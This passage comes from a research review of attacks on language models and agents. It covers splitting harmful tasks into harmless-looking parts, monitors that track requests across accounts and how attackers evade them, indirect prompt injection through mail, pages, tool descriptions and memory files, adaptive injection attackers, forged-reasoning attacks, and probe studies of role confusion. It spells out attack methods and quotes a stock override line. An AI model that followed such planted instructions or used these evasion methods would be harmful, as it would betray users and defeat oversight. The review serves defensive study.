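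Their main experiment used 100 programming exercises with three possible security flaws each. The stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, wrote a correct program without any mention of a flaw, and the weaker model, Meta's Llama 2 70B, then edited the flaw in. GPT-4 judged whether the result both worked and contained the flaw. Claude 3 Opus never produced such a program by itself, and Llama 2 did so in 2.0% of cases. Together they succeeded in 42.7%. When Llama 2 did both steps alone, its rate was 3.3%, so splitting the task wasn't enough without the stronger model's skill.

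That pairing shows the largest gain. Mixtral 8x7B succeeded 25.3% of the time alone and 31.3% with help from Opus. The benefit to an attacker therefore depends on how much the weak model cannot do alone. Nobody jailbroke the strong model in any of these combinations. Better refusal training would not have helped, because the strong model should have answered the request for a correct program.

### DecompBench

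Kothamasu and colleagues designed a benchmark, DecompBench, around attacks of this kind on agents. They set up a simulated workplace with databases, a code repository, chat and file storage, and listed 335 individually neutral actions an agent could take there. They then planned 101 attacks by hand as chains of dependent steps, and used a language model to turn these into 253 harmful tasks. Nearly half of the tasks involve financial crime or tampering with audit records.

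GPT-4o split each task into three to nine parts, with an average of six. It put a harmful value and the action that uses it in separate instructions. With the mail assistant, for example, one request might save an address in a file and a later one forward the invoice to "the address in the file". The agent received the parts one at a time, and the researchers cleared its conversation history after each, as if the parts came from different accounts. Changes to files and databases remained, so each part could build on the last.

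The researchers counted a task as a full success only if every check on the outcome passed. Programs alone handled about three quarters of the checks, and the rest used GPT-4o as a judge. They counted a split task as refused if the agent declined any of its parts.

| Agent | Refused whole | Refused split | Full success whole | Full success split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
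| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

The researchers tested whether an attacker could skip the splitting by giving the whole tasks to a small version of Llama 3.1 with its refusals removed. It refused none of the 253 tasks but completed none of them, and passed only 5.9% of the individual checks. So the tasks need more skill than that model has, and an attacker limited to it would have a reason to want a stronger agent's help.

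But the control is incomplete, because the weak model never received the split versions. Splitting a task hides its purpose and also makes each step easier, and the rise in success reflects both effects. Qwen3-Coder's results give some idea of how much the easier steps helped. It completed about 21% of the whole tasks it didn't refuse and about 33% of the split tasks it didn't refuse, a difference that fewer refusals can't explain. The other six agents refused too many whole tasks for a similar calculation to be very informative, but easier steps probably account for part of their improvement too.

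Two of the most capable agents, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5, succeeded less often on split tasks than the smaller models from the same companies. They also refused more split tasks, but this could account for only about half of the gap for GPT-5.6-sol and a third for Opus 5. After reading the agents' work, Kothamasu and colleagues attributed the failures to overthinking. They ran the larger models only once each. For every agent, most failures on split tasks came from mistakes such as malformed database commands, which a more careful attacker could correct and retry.

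Filters that check each message separately would have stopped few of these tasks. Three guard models, which are language models trained to label unsafe text, each judged about 97% of the 1,522 parts harmless when shown each part on its own. If the other 3% were spread randomly across tasks, a filter that stopped a whole task after one flagged part would catch roughly one in six of the six-part tasks. Attackers used this approach in a 2025 espionage campaign, dividing the work among many requests to Anthropic's coding agent.

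### A weak model that consults a stronger one

In DecompBench, GPT-4o wrote all the parts before the agent began. In *Divide, Consult, Conquer*, Russinovich and colleagues had the weaker of two models split the task and adapt the split as it worked. This model, the organiser, ran on the attacker's own computer with its refusals removed. It worked on the task without revealing the goal to the stronger model, the consultant, but could ask it a narrow technical question when stuck. Each question opened a new session, so the consultant had no record of earlier ones.

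To count only successes that depended on the consultant, the researchers selected tasks from CyBench, a set of hacking puzzles whose answers a program can check. Each task met three conditions: the strong model could solve it when asked directly, the strong model refused it once the researchers added a stricter safety instruction, and the organiser failed it three times with the same supporting software but no consultant. The researchers then gave the organiser three more attempts with the consultant switched on and the stricter instruction still in force.

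| Organiser | Recovered with GPT-5.5 | Recovered with Claude Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8 of 14 | 7 of 9 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2 of 21 | 4 of 15 |

The smaller organiser failed more tasks alone, so it had more to recover, but it recovered fewer. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, because models of similar size also had different results. On BountyBench, a harder set of tasks based on flaws in real software, Gemma-4-31B recovered 3 of 9 tasks with GPT-5.5, while Muse-Glimmer-30B recovered none of 22. In one task the researchers followed closely, Muse kept asking the consultant to read files that only Muse could open, and returned to questions the consultant had already answered. Gemma looked up the local facts itself, asked three questions and tested each answer before moving on.

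The refusals that define the selected tasks came from an instruction the researchers added. Without it, the strong models had solved the same tasks directly under the companies' own safeguards. The study therefore shows that splitting defeats a stricter policy than these companies applied. Some of the recoveries may be due to luck, because an organiser that fails three times can succeed on a later try without help, and the researchers did not give it three more unassisted attempts.

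In a separate test, a judge model scored answers to dangerous biology requests out of 100. Gemma-4-31B averaged 62.3 alone, 75.3 with the supporting software and 83.1 when it could also consult either of two stronger models, so the software added more than the consultation did. An attacker can hide a part of a request only if enough people ask the same thing for legitimate reasons, and consultation helped least when the questions themselves revealed their purpose. GPT-5.5's filters blocked many of those questions.

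### Monitors that look across requests

Since each part looks harmless, a defender has to examine several together, most simply by keeping a record for each user. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tests such "stateful" defences on questions that weak models can't answer and strong ones refuse. Detectors that examine one prompt at a time missed its decomposition attack, while the stateful defences showed promise. Kothamasu and colleagues describe the proposed defence as a buffer that holds the user's last several requests, plus a check for whether they add up to something harmful. They note that an attacker can evade it by opening more accounts or by sending different parts to different models.

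Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, tried to monitor requests without using accounts. Their monitor receives all the requests to a service in one mixed, anonymous stream and compares each new request with all earlier ones. Two small models each convert the request into a list of numbers. The first list represents the request's literal meaning. If it nearly matches the list for an earlier request, the monitor repeats its decision on that request. Otherwise, it blocks the new request if the second list is close enough to that of any earlier request. The model that produces the second list was trained to give similar numbers to parts of the same harmful goal, even when their wording has little in common.

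In the secret-word example, a question about the first letter and a question about the object's purpose share almost no words. Training would have to teach the model that both are part of the same attempt to get the word. The first question always passes because there is no earlier question to compare it with.

Sun and colleagues trained and tested the monitor on 3.62 million requests, and the test used harmful goals absent from the training data. It blocked at least one part of more than 76% of the split goals, with false alarms on fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. It caught attacks at the 2.65th part on average, so the attacker usually had one or two answers by then. Against a live automated attacker, it cut the success rate from about 99% to 9%. The rate rose to 16% when the attacker reworded every part, and to 18% when the attacker used a full copy of the monitor to search for wording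 that would get past it. Failed attempts stay in the monitor's memory, which helps explain why repeated attempts helped the attacker so little.

A false-alarm rate of 0.2% means 2,000 blocked requests in every million harmless ones. If an attack added 100 parts to that traffic, harmless requests would make up at least 95% of everything blocked, even if every part were caught. Some users would probably be blocked more often than others. The harmless requests in the test came from general collections of instructions, whereas a security engineer or a chemist may spend a whole day asking questions that resemble parts of an attack. Russinovich and colleagues raise the same difficulty in the consultation study, since legitimate engineering also builds up technical detail step by step.

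An alternative monitor that reads a window of recent requests caught a comparable share of attacks but raised false alarms on more than 10% of harmless requests. Its designers built it to follow one user's session, and the test removed the information about which user sent each request, so it may do better where account information is reliable.

Memory also limits the monitor. One graphics processor can store about six million past requests, or about an hour of traffic at the 1,700 requests per second the system can handle. Merging similar entries let the monitor keep most of its accuracy with room for only a quarter of the traffic, even when the attacker spaced the parts as widely as the test allowed. But to catch slower attacks, a service must keep some record of everyone's requests for longer, which Sun and colleagues acknowledge is a privacy problem.

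A provider's records don't cover another company's traffic or the attacker's own computer, where the attacker combines the answers. Researchers have proved limits on what monitors that use these records can do when an attacker's accounts can't be linked. A monitor can still make splitting harder by forcing the attacker to maintain more accounts and ask for less through each.

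## Laboratory tests of instructions hidden in content a model reads

Keeping a record of each user's requests can expose some split requests, but it does little against indirect prompt injection, because the user's request is innocent and the attacker has no account to monitor.

### One injection from start to finish

In the mail assistant example, the user asks for a summary of the morning's messages. The assistant has separate tools for reading, searching and sending mail. One of the new messages, a delivery notice from a stranger, contains an instruction for any assistant that reads it to forward the latest invoice to an outside address and leave the forwarding out of the summary.

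| What happens | What a program can check |
| --- | --- |
| The application puts the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request into the context window | Where each part came from |
| The model writes a call to the mail-reading tool | Whether the call is well formed and the user has allowed access to this mailbox |
| The tool returns three emails, one with the planted sentence | The senders, any invisible text, and wording that resembles known attacks |
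| The application adds the emails as a tool message and sends the whole sequence back | Whether the role tag is correct |
| The model computes what comes next, which could be a summary or a search for the invoice | Nothing, because only the model's judgement decides |
| The model finds the invoice and writes a call that sends it to the outside address | The recipient, the attachment and whether the user has approved the message |
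| The model writes a summary that doesn't mention the invoice | Whether the reply matches the application's log of actions |

When the model chooses its next action, its input contains a request for a summary and, later, a sentence that looks like an instruction and could be carried out with one of the assistant's tools. Only the model's training makes it less likely to follow that sentence.

The checks before and after this decision also have limits. A program can't delete every instruction from incoming mail, because ordinary mail contains many legitimate ones, such as a colleague's "please send me the invoice", that belong in the summary. A message to a stranger is suspicious if the user asked only for a summary, but it may be appropriate if the user asked the assistant to deal with the morning's mail. A summary that doesn't mention the attack also removes the user's best chance of noticing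 it. In a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan, contestants tried to hijack agents without the user noticing, and they succeeded against every model.

### Where instructions get in and data gets out

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of these attacks in *Not what you've signed up for*. They built a toy chat application with search, mail, an address book and a memory, and also attacked Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4. They showed that the attacks can work but did not measure how often they succeed.

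Between them, Greshake and colleagues and later researchers have listed many places where an attacker can plant text:

| Place | How the text gets there |
| --- | --- |
| Web page | The attacker publishes it and can use search engine optimisation to raise its ranking |
| Email | The attacker sends it |
| Document | The attacker shares a file or adds one to a collection that the assistant searches |
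| Code repository | The attacker writes it in a README, a configuration file or a code comment |
| Tool description | The attacker offers a tool whose description, which the model reads before choosing a tool, contains it |
| Stored memory | An earlier injection gets the agent to save it |
| Another agent | A hijacked agent passes it on in a message |

*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work in a command-line terminal, adds terminal output, network responses and files produced by a software build. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) also includes images and audio. The instructions need not be visible to a person. Greshake and colleagues put theirs in HTML comments, which a browser doesn't display, and Bing Chat followed them when a user opened the page beside the chat. At the time, Bing Chat ended a session if the user typed a jailbreak,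 but it did not block the same kind of text in a page.

Hidden instructions can make a model leak data without sending email. In one demonstration, planted text instructed Bing Chat to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion. The chatbot asked the user, a supposed journalist, about work and pen names, then offered a link with the name built into its address. Clicking the link would have sent the name to whoever ran the site. An agent that can open web pages can request such an address itself, without the user clicking anything. Search queries can also carry data. Help Net Security's *AI agents can leak company data through simple web searches* describes research in which an agent leaked internal files this way. A rule that covers only the email tool would therefore still let data leak through tools that seem only to read.

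### Getting the planted text read

Planted text has no effect until it enters the model's context window. An assistant that reads every new email loads text planted in an email automatically. When an application holds more material than fits in the window, a retrieval program selects the passages that best match the user's question, and the attack can work only if the planted text is among them. The chance of success is then the chance that the program selects the text multiplied by the chance that the model follows it once selected. If those chances are 2% and 50%, the attack works 1% of the time.

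Greshake and colleagues found that an instruction in a code comment could steer the suggestions of GitHub Copilot, which uses snippets from files the programmer has recently opened. This worked in small examples but much less well in larger programs, where the instruction competed with other code for space in the model's input.

Most test beds omit retrieval and start from text that the agent reads, so their success rates may be about right for email but overstate the danger of any one web page.

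### The first test beds

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 test cases. In one, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and a planted review contains an instruction to book an appointment. Thirty of the attacker instructions are for direct harm, such as transferring money, and 32 are for stealing data. Each test gives the agent tool output that contains the attacker's instruction and records what the agent does next. The data-theft instructions require the agent to fetch private data and then email it to the attacker.

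An agent built on GPT-4 followed the attacker's instructions in 23.6% of cases, and in 47.0% when the attack began with a stock line telling it to ignore earlier instructions. The same line cut the rate for Claude 2 from 11.4% to 3.4%. This was an early sign that the wording of an attack can matter as much as the model. In cases where the attacker tried to steal data, GPT-4 fetched the data about a third of the time, and when it did, it sent the data 98% of the time. These percentages exclude malformed replies. Zhan and colleagues rated the relevance and clarity of replies separately, but they did not require the agent to plan and complete a longer task for the user.

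*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on tasks in four simulated environments, for office work, Slack messaging, travel and banking. It has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives 629 security cases. A later version has more than 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). Code scores each run by comparing the environment before and after, for example to see whether money has moved, so an injection can't influence the score.

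AgentDojo reports the share of user tasks the agent completes with no attack, the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task correctly despite an attack, and the share in which the attacker reaches their goal. The first two are needed because an agent that refused all work would get a perfect score on the third.

In 2024 no model completed more than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. A planted message that claimed to be important and used the right names for the user and the model succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases. When the message used the wrong name for the user, the rate was 23.2%. The success rate also varied by environment, reaching 92% in Slack, where the attacker controlled much of what the agent read. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weak ones tried to follow the planted instruction and failed. No attack succeeded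 in both booking an expensive hotel and emailing out the user's details, although GPT-4o often did one of the two. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) explains that WASP, a test bed for web agents, counts such partial progress separately.

### Why a fixed list of attacks says little

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) reported in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report, that the fixed attacks in these early test beds no longer worked on leading models by mid-2025. Debenedetti and colleagues had already warned that it is extremely easy to build a weak defence that stops any particular attack, and they designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise concluded from its own experiments that evaluations need to be adaptive.

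Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Against Agent*, ran tests on AgentDojo with an attacking model that revised its text after each failure. It began with a library of strategies learned on other cases and models, and had about ten tries per case. It succeeded in 86.7% of 30 test cases against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 53.3% against GPT-5.1 and 40.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 21 scenarios from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public contest covering tool-use, coding and computer-use agents, the rates were 76.2%, 61.9% and 42.9%. The samples are small, but these rates are far above the near-zero rates that fixed attacks were producing.

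The most direct comparison of fixed and revised text comes from web agents. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, took injections that a deployed browsing agent had encountered, along with some from an earlier benchmark, and placed them unchanged in rewritten pages. They then gave 1,024 tasks to seven agents. If the original text failed, other models studied the agent's behaviour and revised the text, for up to 64 tries in total. Five of the agents show the range:

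| Agent | Original text | After revision | After revision, goal is a changed answer | After revision, goal is an action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 look equally safe on the original text, and Sonnet 5 looks worse than both. After the text is revised, Sonnet 5 is the most resistant of the seven models.

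Some of the increase comes from having more tries. If each of 64 tries against GPT-5.5 had an independent 0.49% chance of success, attacks would succeed on about 27% of tasks, but the actual figure was 65%. The same calculation for Sonnet 5 gives 73%, more than twice the actual figure, so most of its tasks must have been much harder to break than the first-try success rate suggested.

Measured success rates also depend on how an attack is scored. Chen and colleagues asked each model whether a page contained an injection, and separately had a judge model decide whether the model followed that injection during a task. Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, compared with 2.1% in the table, which uses a stricter test that counts only attacks that achieved the attacker's whole goal. Across 15 models, about three quarters of the injections that a model followed were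 also flagged by that model when asked. So a model can often recognise an injection and still follow it while working on another task.

Kurakin and colleagues tested whether newer models were still vulnerable to hidden instructions. In each of their 100 scenarios, the attacker tries to trigger one harmless but irrelevant tool call. For example, a user books a tutoring session, and the planted text is meant to make the agent record a blood pressure reading. Sixteen copies of an attacking model work in pairs, share notes and copy from a leaderboard of the best attempts. Each copy gets 20 tries, or 320 per scenario in total. The table shows in how many of the 100 scenarios the attack succeeded.

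| Model under attack | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 13 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27 | 66 | 90 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30 | 69 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89 | 97 | 99 |
| Kimi K3 | 93 | 95 | 99 |
| GLM-5.3 | 93 | 99 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 97 | 99 | 99 |

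The weaker attacker did not break Gemini 4 Argon in any scenario. The stronger attacker broke it in a third of them, often by making the unwanted call look like a step the user's task required. Learning from one scenario to the next helped attackers even more than extra tries. Starting with no stored strategies, Gemini 4 Argon, as the attacker, broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 65 scenarios within 150 tries, but in 95 when it could keep what had worked in earlier scenarios.

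These rates don't carry over directly to theft or fraud. The tests deliberately used harmless goals to measure whether a model ignores instructions from a tool even when nothing about them looks dangerous. Kurakin and colleagues also switched off Google's separate defences and gave their attacker a score for partial success. Someone who sends an email with hidden instructions usually learns only whether the attack worked, though they can rehearse on their own copy of the assistant.

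In the same report, GLM-5.3's attacks on Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded within 150 tries in about 89% of the harmless-goal scenarios. On 80 AgentDojo scenarios with malicious goals, Google's defences on and only 25 tries, they succeeded 6 times. Because the goals, defences and number of tries all changed at once, the comparison can't show which change reduced the attacks' success.

Even a failed adaptive attack is weak evidence of robustness, because the search may have been poor. *RAISED* (2026) reports testing an attack that learns from its successes. Against most of the defended models it never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from, and the paper does not treat these failures as evidence of robustness. Testing a filter only against a fixed list of attacks can also overstate its robustness. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that one filter stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let 28.0%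 through once the attacks adapted.

### The same model in another setting

How often a model follows planted instructions also depends on where they appear. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, tested 13 models on AgentDojo, placing identical text in either a tool's output or its description. Gemini 3 Flash followed the text 8.8% of the time in the output and 74.6% in the description, while GPT-4.1 followed it 54.9% of the time in the output and 6.8% in the description. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 changed order between the two placements, close to the half expected from unrelated rankings. But for the median model, testing only tool outputs understated the worse of the two rates by 1.4 percentage points, and only a few models had large weaknesses that this test missed.

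The software around the model also affects how often it follows planted instructions. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) reports tests of coding agents on repositories containing such instructions. When the instructions were in a configuration file, OpenAI's Codex followed them in 31.0% of runs, against 17.1% for OpenCode, another coding agent running the same GPT-5.4 model. In one task with the instructions in a test file, the rates were 51.3% for Codex and 11.8% for OpenCode. The user's wording may also have an effect. AutoDojo's attacks succeeded more often when the user's request was vague, but the coding results are mixed. Codex followed the instructions in the configuration file in 37.5% of runs after a vague, misspelt request and in 17.5% after a terse one. With about 40 runs each, chance could explain some of that difference.

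Systems that resist more attacks sometimes complete fewer of their users' tasks. In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), ordinary indirect injections succeeded 23.3% of the time against Codex with GPT-5.4 and 16.7% against Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Codex completed 70.0% of the users' tasks under attack and Claude Code only 36.7%. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) describes replaying hidden text found on GitHub to current models. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of 43 runs, which blocked both the attack and the user's task. In six runs it still refused after the researchers removed the hidden text. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused in 16 runs, but in 24 others it finished the task and pointed out the injection.

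### Persistence in memory and spread between agents

Greshake and colleagues showed that an injection can outlast the conversation it arrives in. They gave their toy application a memory where the model could save notes. In one session, the model read planted text that made it save part of the attack as a note. After the researchers reset the application, it behaved normally until the user asked it to recall the last conversation. It then read the note and began talking like a pirate, as the planted text had instructed. Deleting the original page or email would not have removed the note.

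Later attacks don't need access to the memory itself. Chu cites MINJA, in which an attacker plants entries by sending the agent ordinary queries, and the planting succeeds 98.2% of the time. To do harm, an entry must also come up again in a relevant task and influence the model. Chu found no benchmark that tests attacks across sessions, so there is no standard figure for how often the whole sequence succeeds.

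Coding agents use files such as AGENTS.md, which hold standing instructions for a project, as a simple form of memory. Because the agent is supposed to obey these files, a planted instruction is harder to distinguish from a legitimate one. In AutoRedClaw's tests, Codex carried out the attacker's action in more than 60% of cases when the instruction was in AGENTS.md, compared with 23.3% for ordinary injections.

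To show how an injection could spread, Greshake and colleagues sent their toy mail assistant an email telling it to read the user's address book and forward the email's text to the contacts. The assistant did so, and any similar assistant reading the forwarded mail would receive the same instruction. The test used prepared emails inside their own application, so it showed that a model can pass on an attack but did not measure how far the attack would spread.

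An attack that spreads from one assistant to another by email keeps growing only if each hijacked assistant infects more than one other on average. Suppose each writes to 50 contacts, and 10% of them use an assistant that can send mail without approval. If 2% of those assistants follow the hidden instructions, each infection leads to an average of 0.1 new ones and the attack dies out. If 30% follow them, the average is 1.5 and the attack grows. Requiring approval for outgoing mail reduces the number of assistants that can pass the attack on. Unless the hijacked assistants reword the instructions, the same text must also work on different models. Success rates for fixed text are therefore more informative about this kind of attack than about one aimed at a single person.

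## Measurements inside models of who seems to be speaking

Success rates measure how often models follow planted instructions, but don't explain why. A model might register that a sentence came from a web page and follow it anyway, or it might process the sentence as if the user had written it. To distinguish these cases, researchers have measured what happens inside models as they read. This requires access to a model's internal numbers, so almost all the measurements come from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Outside researchers can study closed models such as GPT-5 only through their behaviour.

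### How a linear probe works

A model holds a long list of numbers for each token it reads, and each of its layers updates the list. A linear probe is a formula that estimates a property of the token from these numbers. It multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. Researchers find the weights by fitting them to examples where they already know whether the token has the property.

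Suppose each list had only two numbers, usually close to (3, 1) for tokens in a user message and (1, 3) for tokens in a tool message. A probe could subtract the second number from the first and label a positive result "user". This subtraction gives the numbers weights of +1 and −1, which define a direction. The further a token's numbers lie in that direction, the more user-like its score.

A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses. To find out whether the direction a probe finds affects behaviour, researchers have to change the model's activations along it and see whether the output changes.

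### Style and role tags

A probe trained on real conversations might, for example, learn to recognise questions instead of user tags, because user messages are often questions. To avoid this, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of ordinary web text per model and put each one inside the tags for five roles: system, user, assistant, tool and reasoning. (Reasoning, or chain of thought, is the working that many newer models write before their final answer.) The wording was the same under every tag, so the probe could learn only the effect of the tags.

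They first applied the probe to a short chat with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning on average, while the user's messages scored 3% and the final answers 5%. When they removed all the tags, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text.

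Those figures come from a single conversation, but a larger test on four models had similar results. The researchers moved user messages from 200 real conversations into tool tags, where an agent would find text from a web page.

| Model | User score in user tags | User score in tool tags | Tool score in tool tags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
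| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Ye and colleagues call this role confusion. They conclude that writing style and role tags affect the same internal feature, and that style has the stronger effect. The tags still have some influence, since the tool scores rose from at most about 5% under user tags. A model could also represent the tag in a way this probe doesn't detect. The results for reasoning may be less general than those for user text. In a later write-up, Ye and colleagues say that every model they tested clearly separated user from assistant text, but fewer separated reasoning, which gpt-oss-20b does unusually well.

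Position also affects how strongly text registers as system text. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the very start of the context window scored close to 100% as system text, while a correctly tagged system message 100 tokens in scored about 5%. This may help explain why models sometimes let a user override the system prompt, although the position result comes from only one model.

### Forged reasoning

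If style can make text register as the model's own reasoning, an attacker might be able to exploit the model's reliance on its earlier conclusions. In the secret-word example, a user could add a paragraph that imitates the bot's reasoning and concludes that the bot may reveal the word because it is raining. Ye and colleagues had a language model write such forgeries for the requests in StrongREJECT.

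The attack's success rate rose from near zero to an average of about 60% across six OpenAI models. It exceeded 80% on o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models, and ranged from 17% to 52% on the three GPT-5 models. Absurd and plausible justifications worked about equally well (60% and 63%), so the quality of the argument seems to have mattered little. Leading closed models now mostly resist the attack.

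The researchers also hid forged reasoning in web pages that an agent had to summarise. Planted commands alone got the agent to upload a secret file 0–2% of the time on most models and 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b. Adding forged reasoning raised the rates to 56–70%. A judge model counted any attempt to upload the file as a success, even if the upload failed.

The best evidence that style causes these successes comes from an experiment in which researchers rewrote each forged argument in ordinary prose. Average success on StrongREJECT fell from 61% to 10%. Partial rewrites on gpt-oss-20b had smaller effects. Changing only the sentence structure reduced success to 26%, and replacing one characteristic two-word phrase reduced it to 42%. Even if the rewriting made some arguments less persuasive, that is unlikely to explain the drop, because absurd arguments also worked well.

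Rewriting the forgeries also lowered their probe scores as reasoning, from 79% to 29% on gpt-oss-20b. The model's real reasoning scored 68%, lower than the original forgeries. Across 626 attempts, the success rate rose from 9% in the group with the lowest reasoning scores to 90% in the group with the highest. But half of those attempts were rewritten versions of the other half, so much of this trend probably reflects the same difference between original and rewritten forgeries.

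### Does the measured confusion cause the attack to succeed?

The 1,000 agent trials in which success rose from 2% to 70% tested ordinary planted commands. All used gpt-oss-20b and the same command to upload a file. Ye and colleagues varied only the text around the command, using 212 templates. Some templates stated that the command came from the user. These made up 24% of the total but accounted for all of the top 5% by user score.

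A higher user score still predicted success after the researchers controlled for the role each template claimed. In their statistical model, each 10-percentage-point rise in the score multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8. This is only a correlation, because the trials didn't change the internal score independently of the text. A template that raises the score may also make the command more noticeable or easier to carry out.

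In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) edited the internal numbers directly. They began with probes that distinguish a command the user wants carried out from the same command in a note the user wants summarised. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen example of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen example of the other, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes reached about 0.92 on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, even when quotation marks accompanied one kind of command in training and the other kind in testing.

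So these models do represent the difference between an instruction and data when the user's wording makes it clear. Ye and colleagues' results show that style can override the tags, but they don't show that models have no usable information about where text came from. Willison (2026) therefore goes too far in taking the results to confirm that models cannot distinguish their own privileged text from untrusted input.

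Yu and colleagues then changed the models' internal numbers along the direction that separates instructions from data. On simple constructed tasks, moving Qwen's numbers towards "data" reduced attack success from 46% to 26%. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, the edit barely changed the success rate, which started at 34.6%. Position along this direction still helped distinguish successful AgentDojo attacks from failed ones, with an AUROC of 0.84 at one layer, so a measurement can predict an attack's success even if changing what it measures doesn't prevent the attack.

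The direction also seems to carry information unrelated to who is speaking. The researchers copied Qwen's value along this direction from a weather request into a request for a sum. In later layers, this changed the model's choice of tool 82–98% of the time, even though both requests came from the user.

A direction calculated from successful and failed Slack attacks worked better, reducing success on new Slack attacks from 34.6% to 21.2%. It had much less effect on attacks through other channels, and a similar edit to Llama had no effect on adaptive attacks. These results weaken the case for treating role confusion as a simple switch, but they don't refute Ye and colleagues, because Yu's direction came from the wording of requests instead of from role tags, and the models were smaller and older. A direct test would edit a model along the directions that the tags define.

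Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, partly replicated the correlation on two newer open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B. They adapted the role probe to measure how much planted text resembled system text, whereas Ye and colleagues had measured its resemblance to user text or reasoning. They compared 2,000 attacks per model with 1,000 harmless inputs and calculated separate AUROCs for the attacks that succeeded and those that failed. Three of their five methods show the pattern:

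| Method | What it measures | Qwen, successful / failed attacks | Gemma, successful / failed attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Role probe | Resemblance to system text | 0.82 / 0.63 | 0.80 / 0.76 |
| Attention Tracker | How far the model's focus shifts away from the user's task | 0.95 / 0.69 | 0.89 / 0.64 |
| PIShield | Whether the input contains an injection | 0.64 / 0.90 | 0.82 / 0.98 |

The role probe detected successful attacks better than failed ones, as the role confusion hypothesis predicts, but the difference was small on Gemma. Attention Tracker did better on successful attacks. PIShield was best at detecting failed attacks, perhaps because the most obvious injections are the easiest for a model to reject. This fits the earlier finding that models often follow injections they can identify when asked.

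The selection of attacks may have helped the role probe. Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with successful versions that described the planted instruction as authoritative. These versions made up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, and the added wording could have raised the score even if it didn't cause the attacks to succeed.

### Persona directions

Researchers can also measure how role-play framing affects which character a model adopts when it answers. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models answer the same 240 questions while playing each of 275 characters, including a consultant, a ghost and a pirate. They averaged each model's internal numbers over its answers for each character. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average across all characters to the average for the model's normal answers as an assistant.

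The researchers then tested 1,100 persona jailbreaks from Shah and colleagues' dataset on Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The jailbreaks produced harmful replies 65.3–88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5–4.5% for the same questions without a persona. Pushing the models' internal numbers towards the assistant end of the axis significantly reduced harmful replies, and the models usually still answered the question, but harmlessly. Pushing in the opposite direction slightly increased harmful replies. Because the researchers changed these numbers directly, the results are causal evidence that the axis affects whether persona jailbreaks work.

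A constant push can also change ordinary answers, so Lu and colleagues developed a milder method called activation capping. It acts only when the model moves too far from its usual position on the axis. If h is the model's list of numbers, v is the axis (a direction of length 1) and τ is the lowest position allowed, the update is

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position along the axis. If the position is 2 and the minimum is 5, the update adds 3 along the axis. If the position is already 7, nothing changes.

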